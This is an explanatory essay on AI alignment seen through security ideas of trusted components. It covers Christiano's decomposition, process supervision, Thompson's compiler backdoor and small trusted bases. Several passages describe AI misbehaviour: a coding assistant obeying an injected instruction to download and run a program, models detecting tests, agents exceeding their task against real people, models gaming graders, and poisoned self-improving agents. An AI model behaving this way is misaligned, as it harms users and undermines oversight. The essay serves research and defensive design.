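# Separating trusted from untrusted parts in AI alignment, and working around its central difficulties

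## Background: AI alignment and what it means to trust a component

AI alignment aims to make an artificial intelligence (AI) system pursue what its developers and users intend. A system that pursues something else is misaligned. The obvious approach is to train the whole system until it behaves well, and then rely on it. Some researchers propose a less demanding approach, borrowed from computer security. They would divide the system into a few parts that can do serious damage if they fail and a larger remainder that cannot, so that only the few parts need to be trustworthy. How much this can help with AI depends on what training does to a model and on what engineers mean when they call a part trusted.

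### What training does, and what it leaves open

Programmers write ordinary software instruction by instruction, but an AI model is a neural network, a very large collection of numbers called weights that an automatic procedure sets by trial and correction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes the stages of this process. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. In post-training, developers adapt the base model for use. They may show it good answers to imitate (supervised fine-tuning), or score its own answers and adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely (reinforcement learning). The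 scores come from human judgements or, in mathematics and programming, from automatic checks. Developers alternate between this training and tests until they are satisfied with the results, then connect the model to other software. A model that plans and acts over many steps using tools such as a web browser is called an agent.

Developers do not set the model's aims directly in this process. Training rewards outputs, so it can produce any internal arrangement that yields the right outputs on the training examples. Several such arrangements may exist, and they behave differently outside those examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a simple case in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, so "get the coin" and "go to that place" earned the same reward. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.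 Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralisation, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines it formally. The agent does well by the training objective in training, but in new conditions it pursues a different goal while remaining capable. If it also lost its capability, the failure would be incompetence, which more training of the same kind might well fix.

The reward can also be wrong from the start. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes another experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at giving correct ones.

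*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model built as an equal mixture of two characters, "Alice" and "Bob". Each multiple-choice question was labelled A or B, and the questions were otherwise identical. Alice answered correctly under A and refused under B, while Bob did the reverse. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to A-labelled questions only, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy under A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, but accuracy under B fell from 0.40 to zero, although the model plainly had the knowledge to answer.

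A short mathematical argument explains the result. Suppose a model answers prompt x with response y according to a mixture of policies, π(y|x) = w₁π₁(y|x) + … + wₙπₙ(y|x), where the shares wᵢ add up to one. Let rᵢ be the average reward of policy i on the training tasks. The mixture then earns w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that if the policies stay fixed and training performs gradient ascent on this sum, the share of every policy whose rᵢ is below the highest goes to zero. Because rᵢ doesn't include what a policy does outside the training tasks, training does not select for or against that behavior.

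The researchers planted the refusals themselves and do not expect natural failures to look much like this one. The result shows only that a model's score can rise in training while its performance collapses elsewhere. More training does not always help. In a variant with dates in place of letters, training on tasks marked 2025 left the model underperforming on those marked 2026 and 2027, and further training on 2026 tasks did not improve performance on 2027 tasks. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject, such as harmful advice, can also leave a model misaligned across many subjects. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) discusses this effect alongside goal misgeneralisation.

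Tests before release may not catch all this, because a test is another sample of situations, and a model may be able to tell it from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple statistical classifier could separate test prompts from deployment prompts using the internal activity of each of six models. It scored above 0.7 at the best layer in every model, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model that can tell the two apart may not act on the difference, but inferring that it will behave well in use because it behaved well in a test requires assuming that it doesn't. At least one outside evaluator was unwilling to make that assumption and declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model, because the model too often voiced a suspicion that it was being tested.

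Misaligned behaviour does not require malice, and it has already occurred. The British government's AI Security Institute, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), describes how agents in one of its own cybersecurity tests went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. Two months later, the institute wrote in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that alignment is not solved.

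### Three pieces of advice

One response to this situation is to improve the training. Another is to arrange matters so that less depends on how the training turned out. Researchers who favour the second course give advice that comes to this:

- Separate the trusted parts of a system, or of a research problem, from the untrusted parts.
- Rely on the less trusted parts as little as possible.
- When a problem may turn out to be hard, look for a way to work around it instead of hoping that it is easy.

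A person can accept the advice about parts, which concerns the design of a machine, and reject the advice about hard problems, which concerns the design of a research programme. For example, someone could consistently think that an AI system should have as few trusted parts as possible, since a smaller part is easier to examine, and also that every plan must eventually face the difficulty of controlling a powerful model's goals.

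The advice also has an ambiguity in it, and the trouble lies in the word "trusted".

### Trusted, trustworthy and untrusted

In security engineering, a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy, which states what the system must protect. A component is trustworthy if there is good reason to believe it will behave as required. A component can be trusted without being trustworthy. For example, a bank clerk who holds the key to the vault is trusted. If the clerk empties the vault, the clerk was not trustworthy, but the theft succeeded because the clerk was trusted. An untrusted component is one that can behave in any way, however harmful, without breaking the policy.

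The classic source is a standard for military computers known as the Orange Book (US Department of Defense, 1985). It defines the trusted computing base as "the totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system", including hardware and firmware, which together enforce a security policy. Everything else "need not be trusted to maintain protection". Suppose several people with different security clearances share one machine. Whenever a program requests a file, a mechanism in the operating system compares the file's label with the clearance of the person running the program. Even if a spy wrote the program, it cannot open a file above that person's clearance, provided that the mechanism works, no program can tamper with it, and no request bypasses it. According to the standard's preface, most components in the strongest products can be "completely untrusted".

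A component can be untrusted for one purpose and trusted for another. The spy's program cannot read secret files, but it can garble the letter that its user is typing. In *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security*, the computer scientist Butler Lampson compares security to law. An act can be legal in Britain and illegal in the United States, and in the same way a system is secure only relative to somebody's policy. An AI model that writes software on a machine with no network connection may be untrusted for keeping data secret, but it is trusted for correctness if nobody tests the software before customers use it.

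*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, calls the language model an "untrusted code generator" and recommends that operators validate its output before running it. A few lines later, it lists the model's weights as part of the trusted computing base. Both statements can be true if they concern different properties. A sandbox, a sealed environment for running code, can stop the model's programs from damaging the host machine, whatever the model writes. But it cannot check whether an email the agent has permission to send is the one its user wanted, so that property depends entirely on the model.

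Evidence of trustworthiness also comes in degrees. The Department of Defense's Orange Book graded systems from division D, minimal protection, up to division A, where developers had to support the design with formal methods. Where a manufacturer had added security to an existing system, the trusted base spread over most of that system. Evaluators could do little more than test it, and because no test of something so complex is exhaustive, such systems belonged in the lower classes. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) already described the Orange Book as an interim stage, and the Department of Defense cancelled it in 2002, but the practice of asking for more evidence where more is at stake has continued. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed eighteen senior practitioners and found four ways in which organisations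 establish trust in software that involves AI, which they call operational, engineering, statistical and containment-based. One of the practitioners, an architect of driver-assistance systems, aims for no more than one failure in a hundred million hours, a figure that few other uses of AI would require.

Alignment researchers often use "trusted" and "untrusted" to describe a model's disposition, whereas in security the words describe a component's position in a design. A "trusted" model is usually one they believe is not working against them, perhaps because it is too weak to carry out a deception. An "untrusted" model is one that might be deceiving them. Eric Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* uses the word in this sense when it describes having superintelligent systems that are "individually untrusted" compete with and criticise one another to get trustworthy answers.

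The advice to "rely on untrusted parts as little as possible" is nearly empty in the security sense, because an untrusted part is by definition one that safety does not rely on. In the alignment sense it is real advice, but it could mislead a designer. Someone who believes a model is honest may give it more to do and check it less, and so enlarge the trusted base while feeling that the system has become safer. The security sense is more useful for judging a design, because the designer has to name a property and ask what would happen to it if the component behaved as badly as it could.

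### Four hard cases

A compiler is a program that translates the source code people write into the machine code a computer runs. It has no goals and deceives nobody, so the alignment sense of "trusted" hardly applies to it. In the security sense, it is trusted whenever it translates part of the trusted base, because a translation error can make a sound access check unsound. Engineers usually have fair grounds for thinking a widely used compiler is trustworthy, because many people run it every day and mistranslations tend to be noticed. However, this is much weaker evidence about sabotage than about accidental errors.

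Suppose a company lets an agent act only after a member of staff approves each action. This reviewer is trusted in the alignment sense, because they are on the company's side, and in the security sense, because a mistaken approval lets the harm through. Whether they are trustworthy depends on attention as much as loyalty. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, people were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, or when they thought well of AI. Long use may have a worse effect. One clinical study found that doctors' ability to spot tumours unaided was about 6 per cent lower after some months of working with AI support. Neither study tested the approval of agents' actions, but the results seem likely to carry over. If they do, a reviewer's trustworthiness depends partly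 on the system under review, because a reviewer would stop checking a model that is nearly always right.

A model can also be honest but gullible. Dehghantanha describes a coding assistant that can browse the web and run commands. Its user asks it to find and set up a popular software project. An attacker has added a sentence to the project's description telling any AI that reads it to download and run a certain program, and the assistant does so. The assistant needs no hidden aim to do this, and it would pass a perfect test for deception. It is a trusted component because its commands take effect unchecked, but it is not trustworthy. The survey tells operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. Under that assumption, belief in the model's good intentions adds nothing to the argument for safety.

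The reverse case is a very capable, perhaps hostile, model whose output always passes through a check. For example, the model might write mathematical proofs while a small program verifies every step and discards any proof with a gap. For the property "no false theorem gets accepted", the model is untrusted in the security sense, and its motives don't matter. On this property the hostile prover is safer than the honest assistant, although the alignment usage would suggest the opposite.

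For a model to count as "always checked" here, the check has to cover every way in which the model can affect anything that matters. If a proof checker verifies the model's proof but a mathematician also reads its covering letter, the letter is an unchecked channel. The check also has to be good enough for the property in question. A proof checker examines every step of a proof, but tests examine only a few of a program's countless behaviours, so we still have to trust the model that wrote the program for all the behaviours the tests miss. The model can also decline to produce anything that passes, which does not threaten safety but means that usefulness still depends on the model.

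### How far a trusted base reaches

In each of these cases, the designer was assumed to know which parts the system's safety depends on. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, gave the best-known reason to doubt this in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He starts from the fact that programmers write the C compiler in C itself, so an older copy of the compiler has to translate each new version.

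A compiler can therefore contain something that its source code does not. In Thompson's harmless example, a programmer adds a new symbol by writing the number of the character it stands for in the compiler's source code, then compiles and installs the result. The programmer can then replace the number in the source code with the symbol itself, because the installed compiler already contains the number and passes it on to every later version.

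A saboteur can use the same route. Thompson altered the compiler so that it would recognise the Unix login program and add a secret password to it. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so he described a second alteration, which makes the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both alterations again. The saboteur compiles this version once, installs it, and restores the clean source. From then on, the source code of both the login program and the compiler is clean, but every newly compiled copy of either contains the trap. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". He added that he could as well have chosen an assembler, a loader or hardware microcode, and that such traps are harder to find at lower levels.

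Before hearing this lecture, an owner listing the trusted base would probably have included the login program and the operating system. The list should also have included the compiler, the compiler used to compile it, and so on back. None of these compilers needs to be running, or even present on the machine, when the intruder logs in. The Orange Book partly addressed this by calling for controls over how manufacturers develop and maintain a system. For its highest class, it also required them to show that the customer's copy matched the master copy. It noted that the base depends on people too, since even the best mechanism fails if an administrator enters the wrong clearance.

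Thompson's moral is probably too strong. In 2005, David A. Wheeler published a countermeasure called diverse double-compiling. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey of hidden flaws in neural networks, cites it. A tester rebuilds the suspect compiler from its source code with a second, unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the output bit by bit with the suspect copy. An unexplained difference is grounds for alarm. The method still requires trust, but it replaces the assumption that one compiler is clean with the assumption that two unrelated compilers don't hide the same trap, which is much easier to believe.

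AI development has its own version of this problem. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) studied coding agents that write their own next versions and score themselves on practice tasks. The attacker could supply the practice tasks but could not alter the agent or the model inside it. In some set-ups, later versions of the agent wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, and often kept doing so after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks. The attack is less reliable than Thompson's. It failed for many combinations of model and weakness, and it worked on one of the three systems only after the researchers changed one of that system's internal instructions. But few developers would think to include practice tasks among the things their product's security depends on.

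If a trained model is trusted, the trusted base also includes its training data, the reward, the tests that steered its development and any other models that helped write its code. Keeping the model out of the trusted base avoids most of these dependencies, provided that the correctness of the remaining parts doesn't depend on the model. If a team has an untrusted model write the checker for that model's work, the model is back in the trusted base unless someone verifies the checker by other means.

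## Dividing the alignment problem into parts

Researchers divide the alignment problem into smaller problems that they can work on separately. These sub-problems need not match the parts of the finished system, such as its trusted base and the models kept out of it. For example, a bank's computer system has components such as a login program and a database. Securing it involves sub-problems such as keeping outsiders out and catching dishonest staff, and the login program matters to both. Sometimes a sub-problem has no component of its own. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant developed logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, by listing properties that such a method should have. He found systems with one property, then with several, and finally one with them all, but no part of the final algorithm corresponds to any single property.

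Still, a good division of the problem can show where to divide the system. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues that each sub-problem should involve only a few components, ideally one, so that a team can solve its own problem without undoing another team's work. Many researchers divide alignment into outer alignment, the problem of choosing a training objective that captures what developers want, and inner alignment, the problem of getting a model that pursues that objective. The agent that ignored the coin and went to where it used to be failed at inner alignment. Ideally, outer alignment would depend only on the objective, and inner alignment only on the network and the training algorithm. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) compared the proposals on both, and on whether each could match less careful methods in training cost and final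 performance.

*My decomposition of the alignment problem* argues for dividing the problem because the choices to search through then add up instead of multiplying. If a design has three parts with ten candidates each, testing each part alone takes thirty trials, while testing only whole designs means searching through a thousand combinations.

The saving from dividing the problem is only worth having if the division is a true reduction, meaning that solving all the sub-problems would solve the whole problem and that each sub-problem is easier than the whole. Dividing it into "build a capable AI" and "make sure it is safe" meets the first condition but not the second, because nearly all the difficulty is in making the AI safe.

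### Christiano's three problems

In 2017 Paul Christiano, a computer scientist then working on what he called AI control, divided the problem into three:

- **Reliability.** A model can behave arbitrarily badly on inputs unlike its training examples, and even on a small share of inputs like them.
- **Reward learning.** Training needs an objective close to what people want, and since nobody can write that down, the system has to learn it from human judgement.
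- **Deliberation and amplification.** Human judgement is no longer a sufficient standard once a system should do better than humans. Developers could train a model to produce city plans that sound good to people. To train one whose plans are better than people can judge, they might have to spend billions building the plans to see which worked.

Christiano then argued that solutions to all three would fit together. The process starts with a human expert, H, who is benign, meaning roughly that H is not trying to do harm. Reward learning turns H's judgements into a training signal, and reliable training on that signal produces a model, A, that is less capable than H but much faster. H then gets an hour to think about each question and may consult A thousands of times. With this help, H should be more capable than H alone, and can supply the judgements for training a better model, A⁺. The cycle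 then repeats. If reward learning and reliability work, a benign overseer produces a benign model, and if amplification also works, that model produces a stronger overseer that is still benign. By induction, every model in the sequence is benign.

Christiano did not formalise the argument, and he pointed out a weakness in the induction. Each step may preserve benign behaviour only with high probability, not certainty, and the chance of failure may grow exponentially with the number of steps. If it starts at one in a million and doubles every round, it passes one in a thousand after ten rounds, and after twenty the argument no longer guarantees anything. He put the chance that the basic strategy could eventually work for one broad type of reinforcement learning at "perhaps as high as 50%", and his largest technical doubt was about reliability. The strategy did not cover systems that plan extensively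 with a model of the world, and he expected these to be an obstacle.

### Secure, competitive and scalable

Christiano also set three standards for a solution, and they rule out most research programmes.

A secure solution works even in the "least convenient world", where nature itself behaves like an adversary. This is close to what computer security people call the security mindset. No AI system performs well on every possible input, so Christiano accepts that a bad input may make the system fail, but it should never make the system actively try to hurt people. His main argument for this standard is that when the future is uncertain, it is easy to be too optimistic about whether a method will work. A researcher who has to explain why the method works even when circumstances are against it has less room for this mistake. He adds that AI may arrive during a period of rapid change, with little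 time for trial and error, and that real attackers exist.

A competitive solution lets developers build safe systems that are as capable and efficient as the best anyone could build. Christiano makes this precise using the share of resources that safety requires. Let R be the total resources spent on an AI system and S(R) the part spent on alignment research and the extra overhead of running the system safely. The method succeeds if S(R)/R falls towards zero as systems become more powerful.

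With an imaginary "flat" method, safety always uses a tenth of the total, so S(R) = 0.1R. With an imaginary "square-root" method, S(R) = 5√R.

| Total resources | Flat: cost | Flat: share | Square-root: cost | Square-root: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 50 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 500 | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10% | 5,000 | 0.5% |

The square-root method starts out five times as expensive as the flat method but becomes cheaper once R passes 2,500, and it is the only one of the two that meets the standard. The definition therefore concerns the long run, and it may be the wrong test for a developer who has to compete this year. Christiano seems to allow for this, since in one estimate he said he would be happy with an overhead of 20 per cent. Half of that would come from slower training and half from consulting an overseer who costs a thousand times as much as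 the model but is needed only once in ten thousand calls.

He cares about competitiveness because a developer cannot, on its own, adopt a safety method that makes its systems much less efficient. If safety reduces efficiency, whoever accepts the most risk will build the most efficient systems, and preventing that would take international coordination. It is also much easier to tell that a method reduces efficiency than to predict how large the loss will become.

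A scalable solution keeps working as the underlying learning algorithm grows more powerful. A hand-written reward with a small flaw is not scalable, because a sufficiently capable agent will find the flaw. Christiano worries that if AI speeds up AI research, a method that needs constant repair could fall behind.

One critic of the programme objected that these requirements may be impossible to meet, and that nobody may ever be able to show that they are. Researchers could then spend years finding neither a solution nor a fundamental obstacle, while the systems people actually train turn out to be reliable enough. Christiano replies that he knows of no fundamental obstacle, and that understanding one, if it exists, would help everyone plan. This is a good reason for some people to aim so high, but a weaker reason to reject a method that would reduce the risk from the next generation of systems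 and then fail for later ones.

### Low stakes and rare catastrophes

Christiano later divided the problem differently. *Low stakes alignment* separates situations where no small number of decisions matters much from those where a few decisions can be catastrophic. In the low-stakes case, only average behaviour over a long period matters, and developers can always collect new data and retrain before anything irreversible happens. This requires that AI systems be unable to corrupt their training or seize resources quickly.

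Formally, suppose the AI makes T decisions. Let Uₜ(y) be the expected value of the future if the AI gives output y at step t and an aligned system makes every later decision. Let ρ be the largest difference one output can make to this value, and k the number of steps before training can use new data. The goal is a total value within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned model would have achieved, where O(…) means "up to a constant factor".

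With ρ, k and the constant all equal to 1, the system may lose about 100 units in total over ten thousand decisions, or 0.01 per decision. Over a million decisions it may lose about 1,000 units, or 0.001 per decision. The system makes mistakes, but the average loss falls as it makes more decisions. If a single decision can destroy 10,000 units, however, the permitted loss over ten thousand decisions is a million units. That may be more than everything at stake, in which case the bound is useless.

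Christiano argues that a good enough objective would almost suffice in the low-stakes case. The AI outputs yₜ, whereas an aligned model would output yₜ*. Because Uₜ assumes aligned decisions afterwards, Uₜ₊₁(yₜ₊₁*) = Uₜ(yₜ). The total loss is therefore the sum of the separate losses Uₜ(yₜ*) − Uₜ(yₜ), since the intermediate terms cancel. If developers could compute Uₜ, they could keep training the model to make each of these losses small. Such training provably meets the √T bound for simple (convex) learning problems. Training neural networks is not a convex problem, and Christiano gives only a heuristic argument that they behave similarly.

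The heuristic would fail if training on one year's tasks never helped with the next year's, as with the planted failure in the experiment with dated questions. The total loss would then grow in proportion to time rather than to its square root.

Low-stakes settings can still be dangerous. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change takes thousands of small steps. Things can still deteriorate through those steps if nobody understands what the AI systems are doing. A later reviewer of the essay was more optimistic and declared the low-stakes problem mostly solved. This seems premature, because training on human feedback has already made models more convincing without making them more correct. That is a failure of the objective, and retraining on more feedback of the same kind would reinforce it.

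Rare catastrophes call for other tools, because a failure that occurs once in a billion uses will probably not appear in any test. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* describes the work of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, and lists low probability estimation as one sub-problem. This means estimating how often a model will produce a rare kind of output. In a newer account of the agenda, an ARC researcher describes the aim as inferring this rate from the network's structure, without waiting for an example of the failure, and then training the model until the estimate is acceptably small.

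The same account warns that individually safe parts may be unsafe together. A single neuron cannot be deceptive, but deception in a network would lie in how the neurons interact. An analyst who examined the network neuron by neuron might therefore wrongly conclude that it isn't deceptive. The parts must be simple and also unable to "conspire". The ARC researcher also acknowledges gaps in the list of sub-problems. The question of what to align a model to is the most neglected, and nobody can yet explain how to detect when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons.

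### Supervising the steps

Ought, a research organisation that builds AI tools for reasoning, proposed dividing the model's work. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) contrasts two ways of supervising a system. Developers can supervise outcomes, adjusting the whole system until its final results score well, or they can supervise the process, judging whether each step is the right thing to do. Engineers relied on process when they expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work. Nobody had launched one before, but they understood its modules and the plan for deploying them.

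Suppose someone wants to know whether iron supplements would help them. A process-based system would first clarify the question, then search for studies. It would check whether each study addressed the question, was a randomised trial, and had an acceptable risk of bias. It would discard the studies that fail and summarise the rest, or loosen the question and start again if none remain. People can demonstrate and grade each of these steps, even if nobody can grade the final answer for years.

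Ought gives two reasons to prefer this. Some important tasks, such as forecasting a policy's effects over decades, have no outcomes to train on, and a system that isn't trained on outcomes has no incentive to game the outcome measure.

Dividing a system into named components doesn't ensure that each one does what its name suggests. MuZero, a system that learned Go, chess and shogi, has separate networks meant to represent the position, predict how it will change, and evaluate it. Because its developers trained all three together to maximise reward, the networks need not represent or predict anything a person would recognise. A system that starts out with meaningful steps can also lose them if someone trains the whole system on one overall score because doing so improves that score. Ought concedes that the incentive to do this is strong, and that end-to-end training beat more structured systems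 in vision and language.

The proposal also needs tasks that people can divide, and Wentworth thinks people are bad at dividing them. He cites an experiment by Ought itself, in which each participant spent about five minutes on a programming puzzle, wrote notes in a shared document and passed it on. According to a participant he spoke to, people mostly repeated one another's work, until someone ignored the document and solved the puzzle alone in five minutes. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that the comparison with human groups is misleading, since copies of one AI model would have less office politics and more time to perfect a way of working together. He may be right about politics, but his reply doesn't address the separate complaint that solving a design problem often requires a single mind to hold all the relevant facts.

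Recent studies suggest that whether delegating subtasks helps depends on the task. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes a study in which it helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. The subtasks captured what a conversation was about but not whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. This failure matters because deception is one of the main things alignment researchers want supervision to catch.

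*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) discusses a more selective arrangement, in which models keep the subtasks they are confident about and pass the others to people. But a model would also keep the subtasks it is confidently wrong about. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) adds that the subtasks will still need judgement, and that existing methods cannot recombine uncertain answers whose errors are related. If five answers are each 90 per cent likely to be right and their errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 59 per cent. If they can only be wrong together, through one shared mistake, the chance is 90 per cent. Someone who sees only the five confidence levels cannot tell which case applies.

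When a task is hard to divide, developers can divide the supervision among several people instead. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025), experts in different fields supply "complementary labels", which mark an answer as wrong without identifying the right one. For example, a heart specialist might rule out heart disease without knowing what the patient has.

Much recent work called process supervision is more modest than Ought's plan. Developers keep a single model and grade the steps of its written reasoning. According to *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), rewarding only final answers lets models exploit memorised patterns and other shortcuts, while rewarding steps encourages models to show their working but can produce long, unnecessary chains of reasoning. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025)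 tests a strict version of process supervision that rewards a correct answer only if every step leading to it is also correct.

This requires a grader that can tell whether a step is correct. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that when the grader is itself a trained model, the model in training can learn to exploit the grader's systematic errors, raising its scores without improving its reasoning. In computer security terms, the grader has become part of the trusted base. Grading may also affect what people can learn from reading a model's reasoning, a trade-off that *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) says needs more research.

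### The shell game, and retargeting the search

Wentworth complains more broadly that many alignment proposals play a "shell game" with the hard part of the problem. They move it from one black box to another, making the diagram more complicated without removing the difficulty. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a related objection to work-arounds in general.

Christiano's scheme illustrates the charge. Amplification preserves good behaviour only if the assistant model is benign, which depends on reliable training. Reliable training probably depends on an overseer who can recognise bad behaviour in a model, and for a very capable model that overseer needs amplification. So each part seems to rely on another. This circularity may be harmless, because the overseer in each round relies on the previous round's model, which is weaker and has already passed inspection.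 But the scheme then depends on whether an overseer with a weaker assistant can reliably judge a somewhat stronger model. If that is as hard as the original problem, the division fails the second half of the test for a true reduction.

Wentworth's own proposal, "retarget the search", assumes that a capable model contains a general-purpose search process, which takes a goal and looks for ways to reach it. It also assumes that the model's internal concepts are close enough to human ones for researchers to find a suitable goal among them, such as "what the user intends". With good enough interpretability tools, which reveal what a network is computing, researchers would locate the search process and the concept, then make the concept the search's goal. They would probably have to repeat this during training, before a half-formed search process could cause trouble.

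If retargeting the search worked, researchers could set the model's goal directly, which would eliminate the inner alignment problem but not the outer one. Wentworth accepts that aiming a superintelligent system at a slightly wrong target would be disastrous, and he does not think this simple version is robust enough for such a system. *The Plan* (2023), his later account of his research, still ends with retargeting the search, but he concentrates on sub-problems that would block many different plans, so that his work is still useful if this one fails.

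Shah doubted the assumption about search, because a model cannot consider 10¹⁰⁰ plans and pick the best. It may consider ten, or a million, in which case most of the intelligence lies in whatever generated those plans, and retargeting might leave that unchanged. Wentworth replied that a search process can produce its own shortcuts, and that many of these work for any goal. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which is a useful guide wherever the exit is. He also argued that human minds must contain something retargetable, since people constantly take on new tasks. Shah came to accept that a model could be built this way, but still expected real systems to be more specialised.

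Another participant made the point with Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with rules of thumb for winning. Most of those rules would be useless if someone retargeted the program to keep as many pawns as possible. Similarly, a retargeted AI might have the right goal and still lose to rivals whose rules of thumb fit their goals. The method would then fail Christiano's standard of competitiveness.

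Shah also replied that tools giving only a partial view of the network may be no use for retargeting, which requires researchers to find both the search process and the goal concept. They would still help in a layered scheme such as debate, where AI systems criticise each other before a human judge. One system might point out that its opponent's network is representing the synthesis of a pathogen, and the judge could act on that without understanding anything else about the network. Wentworth agreed that their disagreement depended on these points. Shah conceded that such a clue might not reduce the risk of catastrophe at all, depending on one's other assumptions. It would help most where a judge who misses one clue gets another chance.

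## Keeping the trusted base small

Most of the divisions between trusted and untrusted parts that alignment researchers propose are untried on powerful systems. Operating-system designers have built such divisions and paid people to attack them, and their main rule is to keep the trusted base small. The case for this rule rests partly on a simple probability argument, but mostly on the claim that small things are much easier to check.

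### The sum of failures

Suppose a safety property holds whenever every trusted part does its job. A breach then requires at least one trusted part to fail. If part i fails with probability pᵢ, the chance of a breach is at most the sum of these probabilities:

P(breach) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

If a trusted base has ten parts, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is at most 10 per cent. It is about 9.6 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰) if the parts fail independently, and 1 per cent if they always fail together from one shared cause. The designer doesn't need to know how the failures are related, because the bound holds in every case. Taking five of the ten parts out of the trusted base lowers the bound to 5 per cent.

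The list of trusted parts must be complete, and Thompson's compiler shows how easily a designer can miss one. Any part taken off the list must also be unable to cause a breach. Merging the ten parts and calling the result one part doesn't reduce the risk, because the merged part can have a 10 per cent chance of failing. The designer has to reduce the total opportunity for error, which engineers often measure roughly in lines of code.

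An operating system's kernel is the part that runs with unlimited access to the hardware, so a bug anywhere in it may expose the whole machine. In *The Jury Is In*, Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018) use an optimistic estimate of one bug in every 2,000 lines of code. At that rate, the Linux kernel, which had about 26 million lines at the time, would have about 13,000 bugs, and a kernel of 10,000 lines would have five.

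Five bugs are far fewer than 13,000, but an attacker may need only one. If bugs occur at random and the average is five, the chance of having none is below 1 per cent, so a small trusted base of ordinary quality is still likely to contain errors. Its small size reduces the number of terms in the sum, but its great advantage is that people can read it closely, test it thoroughly or prove it correct, which also lowers each remaining pᵢ.

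Keeping the trusted base small is an old idea in computer security. A reference monitor is a component that decides requests for access, such as the mechanism on a military computer that compares a file's label with a user's clearance. Every request must go through the monitor, no program may be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. If it were too large for that, nobody could be confident that it met the first two requirements.

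Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave a more general version in their 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under their principle of economy of mechanism, designers should keep a protection mechanism as small and simple as possible. Errors in such a mechanism tend to go unnoticed in normal use, because users don't usually try to open files they have no right to see. Somebody has to look for them deliberately, for example by reading the code line by line, which is practical only if there isn't much code.

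### Less trusted code or less privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder also proposed the principle of least privilege, under which each program and user should have only the privileges needed for the job. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein has argued that this principle is a distraction, even though it sounds equivalent to keeping the trusted base small.

Bernstein wrote qmail, a program that sends and receives email for a whole site, because he was tired of security holes in Sendmail, the dominant mail program of the 1990s. In 1997 he offered $500 to the first person to publish a security hole in qmail. In *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0* (2007), he reported that nobody had found one and raised the offer to $1,000. He credited the progress to writing code with fewer bugs, writing less code, and trusting less of it, in the security engineer's sense of "trusted".

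He objects that least privilege reduces the damage from a security hole without closing the hole. The web browser Netscape used a helper program to look up the addresses of websites, and researchers confined the helper so that it could not read the local disk. A bug in the helper still let an attacker seize control of it, send the browser to false addresses and steal the user's web connections. Bugs in the helper could still violate the user's security requirements and needed fixing, just as they had before the confinement.

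Bernstein contrasts this with a program that turns compressed JPEG images into bitmaps. He describes a sandbox in which the program can read one image, write one bitmap, use a limited amount of memory and do nothing else. An attacker who uses a malicious image to take over the program can then choose which bitmap it produces, but could have done that anyway by sending a different image. If the sandbox works, bugs in the converter therefore don't affect security.

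qmail is weaker evidence for a small trusted base than it first appears. Bernstein admits that he put none of its code in a sandbox like this, and that almost any bug in it could have been a hole. In his view, it survived because it was fairly short and had very few bugs. The version of June 1998 had about 125,000 words of code, against 232,000 for a Sendmail release from the previous month, and he knew of four bugs in the whole 1.0 series. The network engineer Stéphane Bortzmeyer objects that this comparison is selective. Bortzmeyer (2010), in *Quelques pensées de Bernstein sur la sécurité*, points out that Bernstein attacks only Sendmail, which few new sites were still using, and never mentions newer rivals such as Postfix and Exim.

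The record did not last, either. Bernstein mentions an unchecked counter that could have overflowed, but says the standard configuration limited memory enough to make it harmless. In 2020 the security company Qualys remotely exploited a flaw of this kind, public since 2005, on a default installation.

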